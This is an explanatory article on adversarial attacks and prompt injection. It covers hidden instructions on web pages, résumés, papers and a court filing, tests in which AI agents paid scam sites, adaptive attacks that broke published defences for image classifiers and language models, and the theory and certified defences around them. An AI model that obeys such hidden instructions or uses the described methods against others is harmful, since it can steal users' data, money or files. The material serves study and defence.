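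Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden instructions for an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. Some tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several contained commands to delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and attributed most of the injections it saw to individual site owners trying things out.

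The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Its finding that the attacks were unsophisticated is also partly a result of its method, because a search for familiar phrases misses attacks that are worded differently. It would probably have missed Aim's email, which never mentioned AI. The archive also leaves out most social media.

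The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week. Help Net Security reports that one page it found contained a complete PayPal transaction, with steps for any AI agent able to make payments. Forcepoint also found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

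Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) investigated whether such pages work, using two live scam sites and 26 language models. The results are fairly reassuring about most of the models, even though Zscaler sells security products and benefits if customers think the danger is serious.

The first site imitated the documentation for a Python package. The site's metadata and off-screen text presented a $3 licence as the routine way to clear an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a test environment without real money. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

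Human visitors to the site also saw payment options, and Zscaler does not report a test with the hidden text removed, so the visible page may account for some of the effect. The scammers' cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so those payments are poor evidence that any agent was deceived.

The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text described it as the official address. Zscaler asked the models which addresses they could trust. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they were also shown the genuine DeBank site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when shown other web pages but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake was the only page.

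When models had a trusted page for comparison, failures fell from one model in 26 to none. This is the expected direction, but the difference is too small to show how much such a page helps. An agent may also lack a trusted page when it needs one most, because people often send agents to the web to find the right site.

### Résumés, papers and a court filing

Zhang and colleagues looked for hidden text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, dating from July 2019 to December 2025. Their software flagged 2,030, or about 1%. From a manual check of part of the collection, they estimated that 14% of flagged résumés were false alarms.

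They consider 1% a lower bound because the software may have missed some cases. They read 100 résumés that two different methods had passed as clean and found no hidden text. This is limited reassurance, because even if 1% of the passed résumés contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 37% of the time.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Their applicants hid lists of skills, made-up experience or text copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues count all of these as prompt injection, but under the narrower definition, which requires the model to take the text as an instruction, their figures imply only about 140 cases, or one résumé in 1,400.

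On a résumé, hidden keywords may well work better than hidden instructions. Screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education before comparing candidates. It puts a hidden skill in the same field as a visible one, but an instruction to hire the applicant doesn't belong in any field, so the software may drop it.

The practice is also older than language-model screening. In the longer-running dataset, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection encouraged applicants at first, and that some later held back for fear of being caught. In the other dataset, the share also fell, but the total number of résumés grew faster, so the estimated number of flagged résumés kept growing.

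They did not test whether the hidden text got anyone a job. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which planted self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them did it. The benefit collapsed once many candidates did it.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found that academics had also hidden requests for positive reviews in draft papers from 14 institutions, and Zhicheng Lin later identified 18 affected manuscripts. One author defended the text as a trap for reviewers who secretly used AI. Lin rejected this defense because a trap would tell the model not to review the paper, while these prompts asked for praise.

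On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in a Connecticut court and used tiny white type to hide instructions to AI systems in it. Any system that processed the motion was to agree with it and help reverse a clerk's ruling. In a decision of 6 August, quoted at length in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), the judge described the technique as an attempt to pass off the filer's command as one from the system's operator. After the court warned against concealed text, the plaintiff hid more messages in later filings, including two made on the morning of the hearing. At the hearing, the plaintiff claimed to have been auditing the court's AI systems.

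The attempt could not have worked, because the court doesn't use AI to review filings. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden "Prompt-Injection" Text In Filings*, the judge denied the motion after reading a printed copy and held that the attempt was itself misconduct. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that 404 Media tried the motion on ChatGPT, which also proposed denying it. When asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed and ignored them. The judge had one foreign precedent, a Brazilian labour court's decision that May to sanction lawyers over similar white text.

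Cases like these become public because somebody noticed the text. They are poor evidence of how often hidden instructions succeed, since a successful one may never be discovered.

### Comparing what people see with what software extracts

The Connecticut plaintiff's hidden text was noticed because his filings had more white space than his earlier ones. Software can check every document for similar signs. One of Zhang and colleagues' two methods looks for text that is too small, too close to the background colour or otherwise invisible, then asks a language model whether each suspicious passage looks deliberately hidden. The other gives a model a picture of the page and the extracted text, and asks what appears only in the extracted text.

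Both methods flagged 517 of about 62,000 résumés. The researchers read 100 of these, and all contained deliberately hidden material. When only one method flagged a résumé, it was wrong about half the time. Some of these errors came from decorative text or leftovers of file conversion, and others from the model mistaking visible text for hidden text. The first method took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent per résumé, while the full comparison took 25 seconds and cost a little over a cent.

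Detectors that examine only the extracted text did far worse. Zhang and colleagues tried three on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden material. One found seven of the 100, another found five, and the third found 87 but also flagged more than 9,000 clean résumés. The extracted text gives these detectors little evidence. A hidden list of programming languages is suspicious because a person looking at the page can't see it, but in the extracted text it reads exactly like a visible list.

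The judge sanctioned the plaintiff by requiring paper filings, which removed the mismatch between what a machine reads and what people see. White text disappears when a page is printed, and scanning the page can't recover it. The plaintiff objected to 404 Media that faint grey text might still survive printing and scanning, which is true, but a careful reader might also see it.

None of this would have stopped EchoLeak, because the researchers wrote their instructions as guidance to an employee. Comparing the displayed email with its extracted text would have revealed no hidden passage. A reviewer would have had to judge whether a request in an ordinary-looking message was really meant for its recipient. Ravia considers this inherently difficult, though not impossible, because companies constantly send their staff instructions.

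## The view that the advantage is built into learning

Some theorists doubt that better training will ever remove the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Their geometric argument is that when an input consists of many numbers, almost every input may lie close to one that the model labels differently, whatever the model. Their other argument, from the theory of computation, is that a model without these weaknesses may exist but finding it could take far too long. Both arguments rest on proofs, so the disagreement is mostly about whether real tasks meet the proofs' conditions.

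### Nearly every point is close to a boundary

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) begins with inputs that are lists of n numbers whose squares add up to 1. If n is 3, these inputs form the surface of a ball with radius 1, and mathematicians call the set a sphere for larger n too. A classifier divides the sphere into regions, one for each label.

Suppose the boundary between two labels runs along the equator of a ball with radius 1. On an ordinary ball, about 10% of the northern hemisphere lies within 0.1 of the equator, but in 1,000 dimensions more than 99% of it does. The squares of a point's 1,000 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.03. The point's height above the equator is one of those coordinates, so very few points are as high as 0.1.

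Real boundaries are more irregular, but that only makes things worse for the defender. Take any set that fills at least half the sphere, and add every point within a distance ε of it. By the isoperimetric inequality, which Lévy and Pellegrino published for the sphere in 1951, the enlarged set is smallest when the original set is a half-sphere. Even then, it covers at least this share of the sphere:

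1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

The proof starts with a class whose label the classifier gives to no more than half the sphere. Such a class always exists because at most one label can cover more than half. The other labels cover at least half, and the formula gives the share of the sphere that lies in their regions or within ε of them. A member of the chosen class is safe only if it lies outside this enlarged set, so the safe points fill at most √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.

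Now let V be the density of the class at its densest point, compared with an even spread over the sphere. The chance that a random member of the class falls among the safe points is at most V times their share. So with probability at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

the classifier either gets that member wrong already, or an attacker can make it do so with a change of at most ε.

If the class is spread evenly, V is 1. For 1,000 dimensions and a distance of 0.1, the exponent is −999 × 0.01 / 2 = −4.995, and the safe share is at most 0.627 × 0.00677 ≈ 0.0042. At least about 99.6% of the class's members are therefore already misclassified or open to attack. A distance of 0.1 is short, since two random points on this sphere are usually about 1.57 apart. The result holds for every possible classifier, including any from future training methods.

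### How the data are spread

The theorem's guarantee depends almost entirely on V. If the class is 1,000 times as dense as an even spread, the lower bound becomes 1 − 4.2 = −3.2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't be below zero. The bound stops being informative once V passes about 236.

But a density of 1,000 protects only at small distances, because at a distance of 0.15 the bound is back above 99%. For protection at larger distances, V has to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Classes of pictures can easily be that dense.

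Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for pictures whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If U is the peak density of the class relative to an even spread, and the attacker's budget limits the straight-line distance, the bound is

1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For a class spread evenly over all possible pixel values and a change of length 1, this comes to 99.97%, but pictures from such a class would look like static. If a class of 1,000-pixel pictures is instead spread evenly over only half the brightness range at each pixel, U is 2^1000, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, and the bound guarantees nothing for changes shorter than about 10.5. Two random pictures from that class would typically be only about 6.5 apart, so swapping one for the other would be a smaller change than that.

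The guarantee also depends on how one measures a change. For evenly spread pictures of 10,000 pixels, an attacker who may alter any 250 pixels can get an error on about 99.6% of the class, again counting pictures that are already misclassified. If the budget instead limits the largest change to any pixel, as it does in many experiments, the bound guarantees almost nothing. For example, if a classifier's answer depends only on whether one particular pixel is above half brightness, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the answer only on the roughly 6% of pictures in which that pixel is within 8/255 of half brightness.

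To separate the effect of dimension from that of the data, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset by replacing every pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. Ordinary classifiers trained on the enlarged digits were much easier to fool, but the enlarged task is no harder to defend in principle. A defender could average every block and then use a classifier for the original size. Averaging divides the length of any change by at least b, and enlarging a picture multiplies the picture's own length, measured the same way, by b. The best possible defence is therefore as good as before relative to the length of the picture, and the extra weakness came from training. Classifiers that had gone through adversarial training did withstand changes that grew in proportion to b.

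Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits of 56 × 56 pixels with the photographs in CIFAR-10. The inputs have almost the same number of values, 3,136 and 3,072, and both tasks have ten classes. The photograph classifiers were still far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers conclude that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data rather than its dimension. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, which makes the class dense, while photographs vary more. They say that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the limit depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of change, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

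Human vision is also a problem for the geometric argument. The theorem covers every way of sorting inputs into classes, including a person's. If photographs met its conditions for small ε, nearly every photograph could be changed slightly so that people saw something different in it, but most photographs can't be. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, therefore treat people as evidence that robust image classifiers exist, though they note that people also make some errors.

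A variant of the argument avoids this difficulty by starting from a classifier's mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the set of misclassified inputs can be small and still be close to a great many points. Suppose the data are spread evenly over the 1,000-dimensional sphere and a classifier is right 99% of the time. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all points lie within about 0.07 of a mistake, and at least 99% lie within about 0.15. The argument only requires the classifier to be imperfect, so the correct labels can be perfectly stable. But this version also needs spread-out data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

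The failure of a network also doesn't prove that every classifier must fail. In another 2018 experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere with the same centre. Most points had adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues point out that a classifier measuring distance from the centre would have been robust.

### A robust classifier that is too hard to find

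Those networks missed a simple solution, but in other tasks every practical learning algorithm might miss the solution. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn consider four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't yet discovered the right algorithm.

"Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints" argues that the obstacle to robust learning may be computation and is probably not data. It proves that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm with unlimited computing time could find one from fairly few examples. It then constructs a task in which ordinary learning is easy but robust learning takes exponentially many queries for any algorithm that works from statistical averages of the data, as most known learning algorithms do.

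*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) gives a simpler construction based on cryptography. It uses a pseudorandom function, a rule that uses a secret key to turn any string x into a single bit, F(x). Anyone with the key can compute the bit quickly, but the bits look random to anyone without it.

Every input in the task starts with a bit that gives its label, 0 or 1. The rest of the input is an error-correcting encoding of x and one more bit, which is F(x) for class 0 and the opposite of F(x) for class 1. A decoder can recover x and this last bit even if an attacker changes an eighth of the input.

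An ordinary learner quickly learns that the first bit gives the label, and reaches 100% accuracy. If an attacker then sets the first bit to 0 in every input, accuracy falls to 50%. A robust classifier exists that ignores the first bit, decodes the rest, computes F(x) with the key and compares the result with the stored bit. But a learner without the key would have to predict F(x) for new strings, which no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing.

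More data wouldn't help. If the key has 256 bits, each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so 300 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one. But to find it, the learner would have to try up to 2^256 keys, which no computer could do.

The first bit is an extreme case of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in image datasets. It predicts the label perfectly, and an attacker can reverse it with the smallest possible change.

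Bubeck, Lee and colleagues had already based a task of this kind on a standard cryptographic assumption in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018). Degwekar and colleagues observe that the efficient robust classifier for that task tolerates only a small, fixed number of changed bits, a weakness that error-correcting codes remove. They also construct tasks for which robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run, so even a defender who knew one couldn't use it.

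### Whether real tasks are like this

No operator has a task like these, as the researchers who invented them point out. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn say the most important open question for their thesis is whether a similar result holds for natural data.

Degwekar and colleagues offer a reason for optimism. They prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is hard, the task yields a one-way function, a basic ingredient of cryptography that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. They would be surprised if a natural task such as sorting photographs yielded cryptography, so they suggest that efficient ways to learn robust classifiers for natural tasks may exist but remain undiscovered. However, the proof counts a task as hard to learn only if a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. A natural task could be hard in a weaker sense without producing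 any cryptography.

A theorem in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, November 2026) supports the optimistic view for one simple kind of data, inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution (the many-dimensional version of the bell curve). The theorem applies to classifiers with few inputs near their boundary, meaning that for every distance r, the chance that an input lies within r of the boundary is at most K · r, where K is a constant.

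Earlier algorithms could come within an error s of the best such classifier in roughly d^(K²/s²) steps, where d is the number of dimensions. But the classifier they produced could be fragile, even though the ones it was compared with were robust. The new algorithm learns a function with one extra input, which it uses to track how far the prediction could rise or fall within a given distance. A constraint on the function's slope keeps these limits consistent with the prediction. The resulting classifier is both accurate and robust, and the running time is nearly the same as before as long as K · r is no larger than about s.

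Real photographs aren't Gaussian, and the algorithm is far from practical. With 1,000 dimensions, K = 1 and s = 0.1, the formula gives 1,000^100 steps. The guarantee also covers only distances below 1, while a typical input in 1,000 dimensions has a length of about 32. If such inputs are scaled to a sphere of radius 1, the limit becomes about 0.03. This is well below the 0.1 in the geometric example, so the two results don't conflict. Lange and colleagues add that with no assumption about the data, learning this class of classifiers can take exponentially many examples.

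Computational hardness can also protect the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task in which every input carries a digital signature and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every signature, but an attacker with realistic computing power can't forge one. In another task, the classifier can't reject inputs, yet attackers with realistic computing power almost never succeed, while unlimited ones can make the classifier no more accurate than guessing.

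These tasks are artificial too. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that critics might call the result ad hoc, but reply that nobody had proved before that hardness could help the defender. In practice, a signature only shows where an input came from, so a camera that signed its pictures would also sign a picture of a road sign with an attacker's sticker on it.

### Checking an attack and checking a defence

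Marro and Lombardi's theorem compares the two sides more directly, for networks built from a common unit called ReLU. The attacker's problem is NP-complete, while the defender's is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, because the defender's solutions are harder to check. An attacker can test an adversarial example with one run of the network.

A defender who proposes parameters θ has no such quick test, because they would have to show that no input within the budget changes the answer. Σ₂ᴾ contains problems of this form, where the task is to decide whether some choice works against every possible response. Even with a machine that solves any NP problem in one step, the defender would still have to search the possible parameters, using the machine to test each one.

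The proof turns logical formulas into networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − a gives "not a" and ReLU(a + b − 1) gives "a and b", so ReLU networks can compute any logical formula. Suppose the formula is false for the original input, and the attacker can set every input value to 0 or 1 within the budget. An adversarial example is then a set of values that makes the formula true. Finding one is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

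To model the defender's task, Marro and Lombardi turn some of the formula's variables into the network's parameters and leave the rest as inputs. The defender has to set the parameters so that no choice of inputs changes the answer. This task matches a logical problem known to be at least as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᴾ.

Marro and Lombardi expect the gap to matter in practice, since logical problems with the extra "for all" quantifier are usually much harder to solve than plain satisfiability. They also point to the long record of broken defences, though the attackers moving second could also explain that record.

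The gap also depends on an unproved conjecture, that Σ₂ᴾ is strictly larger than NP. Such conjectures can turn out to be false. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The proof gives an algorithm that solves satisfiability problems with three variables per condition in less than exponential time. This doesn't close the gap between attacker and defender, but it means that an NP-complete problem doesn't necessarily take exponential time. The gap would disappear if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved quickly. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that this question was still open in late November.

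### Checking each input as it arrives

The theorem applies to defences that training builds into the model. Counter-Attack instead runs its own attack on every input, so the defender only needs to determine whether some change within ε of that input alters the model's answer, which is an NP problem.

The attacker now needs a budget larger than ε and has a harder task. They have to find an input that the model gets wrong and that also passes the check, meaning that no further change within ε alters the model's answer. The "for all" condition is now part of the attacker's problem. Marro and Lombardi show that no defence can do better in these terms, because attacking a classifier is never more than one level harder than running it. They also expect evasion to be easy in practice if the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

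An exact check takes a lot of computation. Marro and Lombardi's experiments used networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, yet took 45,000 core-hours, or roughly an hour on one processor core for each combination of picture and network. Even then, the solver failed to determine the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example in about 12% of cases on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10.

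Standard attacks with faster settings took about eight hours on a single desktop computer. A quick attack that finds an adversarial example shows that the input is close to a boundary, but a quick attack may also miss a nearby boundary. The quick attacks' estimates of distance were consistent enough that a simple formula could correct most of the error. However, Marro and Lombardi measured this on ordinary test pictures, whereas an attacker would search for inputs on which the quick check fails, and could practise against a copy of the check before sending anything to the operator.

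## The view that the advantage comes from moving second

Many researchers who test defences give a more practical explanation, which is that the attacker moves second. A defender has to choose a design and release it, and that design must then handle every input anyone might send. The attacker has time to study the finished design and needs only one input that works.

Goodfellow and Papernot made this case in 2017, when they compared the defences of the time to a game of whack-a-mole. A model trained to resist fast attacks, calculated in a single step, usually resisted new attacks of that kind, but slower attacks that took many small steps usually fooled it. They pointed out that a model normally has to work well on only a tiny share of the inputs it could receive, while a secure model has to work well on all of them. Even a small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker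 who may change each value by up to eight levels in either direction can choose from as many as 17^3072 versions of the picture, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

### Why hiding the gradient looks like a defence

Someone attacking an image classifier usually calculates how the model's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. These responses make up the gradient, which the attacker uses to decide which way to change each pixel. A defender can therefore stop many attacks by making the gradient useless, without correcting any of the model's mistakes.

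Goodfellow and Papernot describe a classifier that outputs "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". Tiny changes to the picture move these percentages, so an attacker can see which changes make "cat" more likely. If the operator reports only "airplane", tiny changes have no visible effect. But the model still mistakes the same pictures for cats, and the attacker can find some of them with a surrogate model that does have a usable gradient.

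The linear classifier of cats and dogs described earlier shows how little this kind of hiding achieves. Moving each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.01 in the right direction lowered a picture's score from 0.6 to −0.4. If the defender rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 0.02 before classifying, a change of 0.0001 to a pixel nearly always disappears, so an attack that relies on tiny changes has no gradient to follow.

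An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when choosing directions and move every pixel by 0.01 as before. About half the pixels then cross a rounding threshold and jump by 0.02, while the others return to their old values. The average change is still 0.01, so the score still falls to about −0.4. But this defence would look excellent in a test with the usual attack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced the problem to three kinds of design. Some defences contain a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others add randomness, so a single measurement of the gradient is misleading and the attacker has to average many. Others pass the input through so many computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

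They also listed five warning signs that the attack used to test a model is probably failing for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. For instance, an attacker who can't see the weights does better than one who can, or an attacker who may change a picture without limit sometimes fails.

Defenders then began to use the list as a test for their defences to pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that the five signs don't capture every case of a hidden gradient, so a defence that shows none of them may still have hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning when they published the list.

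### Four years of re-testing

The best evidence for the view comes from testing published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they tried. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018, all of which were supposed to withstand white-box attackers.

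Seven of the nine defences relied on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets the defenders had chosen. Four of the seven, tested on their own, left the model with 0% accuracy under attack, and the others left it with 5%, 9% and 55%. The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both used adversarial training, and kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

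Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences to represent a range of ideas, circumvented all of them, and found that most added no robustness.

The original teams had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without fitting it to their own defence. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than those in the original tests and needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how researchers tested, and that nobody could automate adaptive attacks because each defence needs its own attack.

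Automation has since become more realistic. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models could break published defences without human help. One agent broke 13% of the real defences, and a stronger model broke 21%. Agents have improved a great deal since those results were published in March 2025. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that research agents had discovered white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. A defender could use such agents to try attacks before release, although attackers can also use them afterwards.

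### The same mistake with language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise on 12 defences for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper appeared in October 2025 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injections, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

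Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Spotlighting, for example, adds markers that help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, succeeded against it about 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign instead trains the model on examples of injections. The same fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it, and the adaptive attack raised this to 96%.

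A fixed test mostly shows whether a defence handles attacks that its designers could look up. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break once somebody tried a new attack. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. In the cases where they compared these people with an automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one person succeeded in every case.

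Together, these three re-tests at least partly defeated 32 of 34 defences. But Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail rather than how much work that would take.

### What attackers learn from failed attempts

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, come closer to measuring the work. They built 21 scenarios in which one language model plants text in material that another model has to handle. The attacking model sees the reply and can try again, up to 15 times, while the defending model starts afresh each time. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which have successors, took both roles in 945 contests.

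On the first attempt, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of the time, respectively, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended.

The increase came from studying the defender, as the view predicts, and not from persistence alone. In three of the scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker with the same 15 attempts but no record of them won none of 36.

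Memory also helped the defender. In another experiment, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests when the defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, and 17 of 54 when the model remembered them. A real attacker might take away this advantage by opening a new session for every attempt.

Successful attacks were also specific to their targets. When Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests, the messages worked again in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% of trials against the other two. A model tested on attacks that defeated a different model can therefore look much safer than it is.

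A partial fix by Jain and colleagues worked in one scenario but not in another. They added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust its main task over later additions that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 13 of 45 to none in a scenario where the attacker forged reviewers' scores for a research paper, but stayed at 18 of 45 in one where the model had to protect a password.

The gap between first and later attempts is probably larger here than it would be on randomly selected tasks. During development, Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios so that attacks could succeed gradually, which makes immediate success less likely. Most combinations of attacker, defender and scenario also had only five contests.

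### What the order of moves leaves unexplained

Moving second helps only if there is a weakness to find. Cipher designers also publish first, and attackers can then study the cipher for decades. As Nasr and colleagues note, security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has a lot of computing power. Good ciphers remain secure under these conditions, so the order of moves can't explain the attackers' success by itself. Machine learning models must also have failures that attackers can find with a realistic amount of work. In the toy game with three possible inputs, most of the robust risk likewise remained after the attacker lost the last move.

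The re-tests by Tramèr and colleagues are open to a similar doubt because they used techniques that already existed. Many of the 13 defences were therefore probably weak when they were published, and their designers could have discovered this. The results are strong evidence of poor testing, but weaker evidence that a defender who tested well would still have lost.

### Proofs that cover every response

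One reply to this view is that a defender can use a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer. Within that budget, the attacker gains nothing by moving second, because the proof already covers every change they could choose.

Goodfellow and Papernot had hoped for something like this. They drew on differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees a limit on what anyone can learn about one person from a computation on many people's data, whatever else they know. Lecuyer and colleagues later used the mathematics of differential privacy to certify an image classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the strongest guarantee the method allows.

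Randomized smoothing can be used with any classifier. The defender makes many copies of the input picture and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, drawing each amount separately from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the system outputs the most common label.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change to the picture shorter than

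R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, which is measured from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and a noisy copy gets the label "cat" with probability 0.99 and "dog" with probability 0.01. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so

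R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The proof works because an attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is short compared with σ. With two labels, the worst case for the defender is a classifier whose boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. In that case, after a change of length r, the probability of "cat" is Φ(2.33 − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. For a change of length 1, this is Φ(0.33), or about 0.63, so "cat" is still the more likely label. The probability falls to one half at a length of 1.16.

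The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so a defender can use a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from the two probabilities alone.

The guarantee reduces accuracy and takes a lot of computation. With σ at 0.5, the smoothed classifier labelled 57% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. It was provably correct on 37% under any change of length up to 1, and on 19% under any change of length up to 2. The defender also has to estimate p_A by sampling. To be 99.9% sure that p_A is at least 0.99, they need at least 688 noisy copies of a single picture, all given the same label by the classifier. Fenaux and colleagues think provable defences are often impractical for this reason.

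A radius of 1.16 also covers only small changes when they are spread across a whole image. It covers any change to a single colour value, since the largest possible one has a length of 1. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, three for each pixel, and changing each by one step out of 255 gives a length of about 1.52. The certificate would therefore not cover a change like the one that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon. On the tiny CIFAR-10 pictures, it would cover a change of about five steps per value, while attacks are usually allowed eight.

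A different kind of noise wouldn't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each of a picture's d values. For a given noise level, the largest change per value that a method using such noise can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, whatever the distribution.

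This is less damaging when d grows only because pictures have a higher resolution. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures remain recognisable under stronger noise. If a picture becomes twice as wide and twice as tall, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so the defender can double σ. That cancels the doubling of √d, so the certified change per pixel stays the same, though it was already small.

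Other certified defences limit how fast the model's output can change as the picture changes. If the score changes by at most K per unit of length of the change to the picture, and the picture's score is s, then no change shorter than |s|/K can move the score across zero. For the classifier of cats and dogs, K is 1, so a picture with a score of 0.6 is safe from every change shorter than 0.6. The attack that moved all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 had a length of 1, so this guarantee does not cover it.

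Deep networks make K hard to control, and most models of this kind had no more than 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. They raised the share of ImageNet photographs with a provably correct answer under changes of length up to 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier models of this type. Their guarantee needs no sampling, and results were still improving as the models grew.

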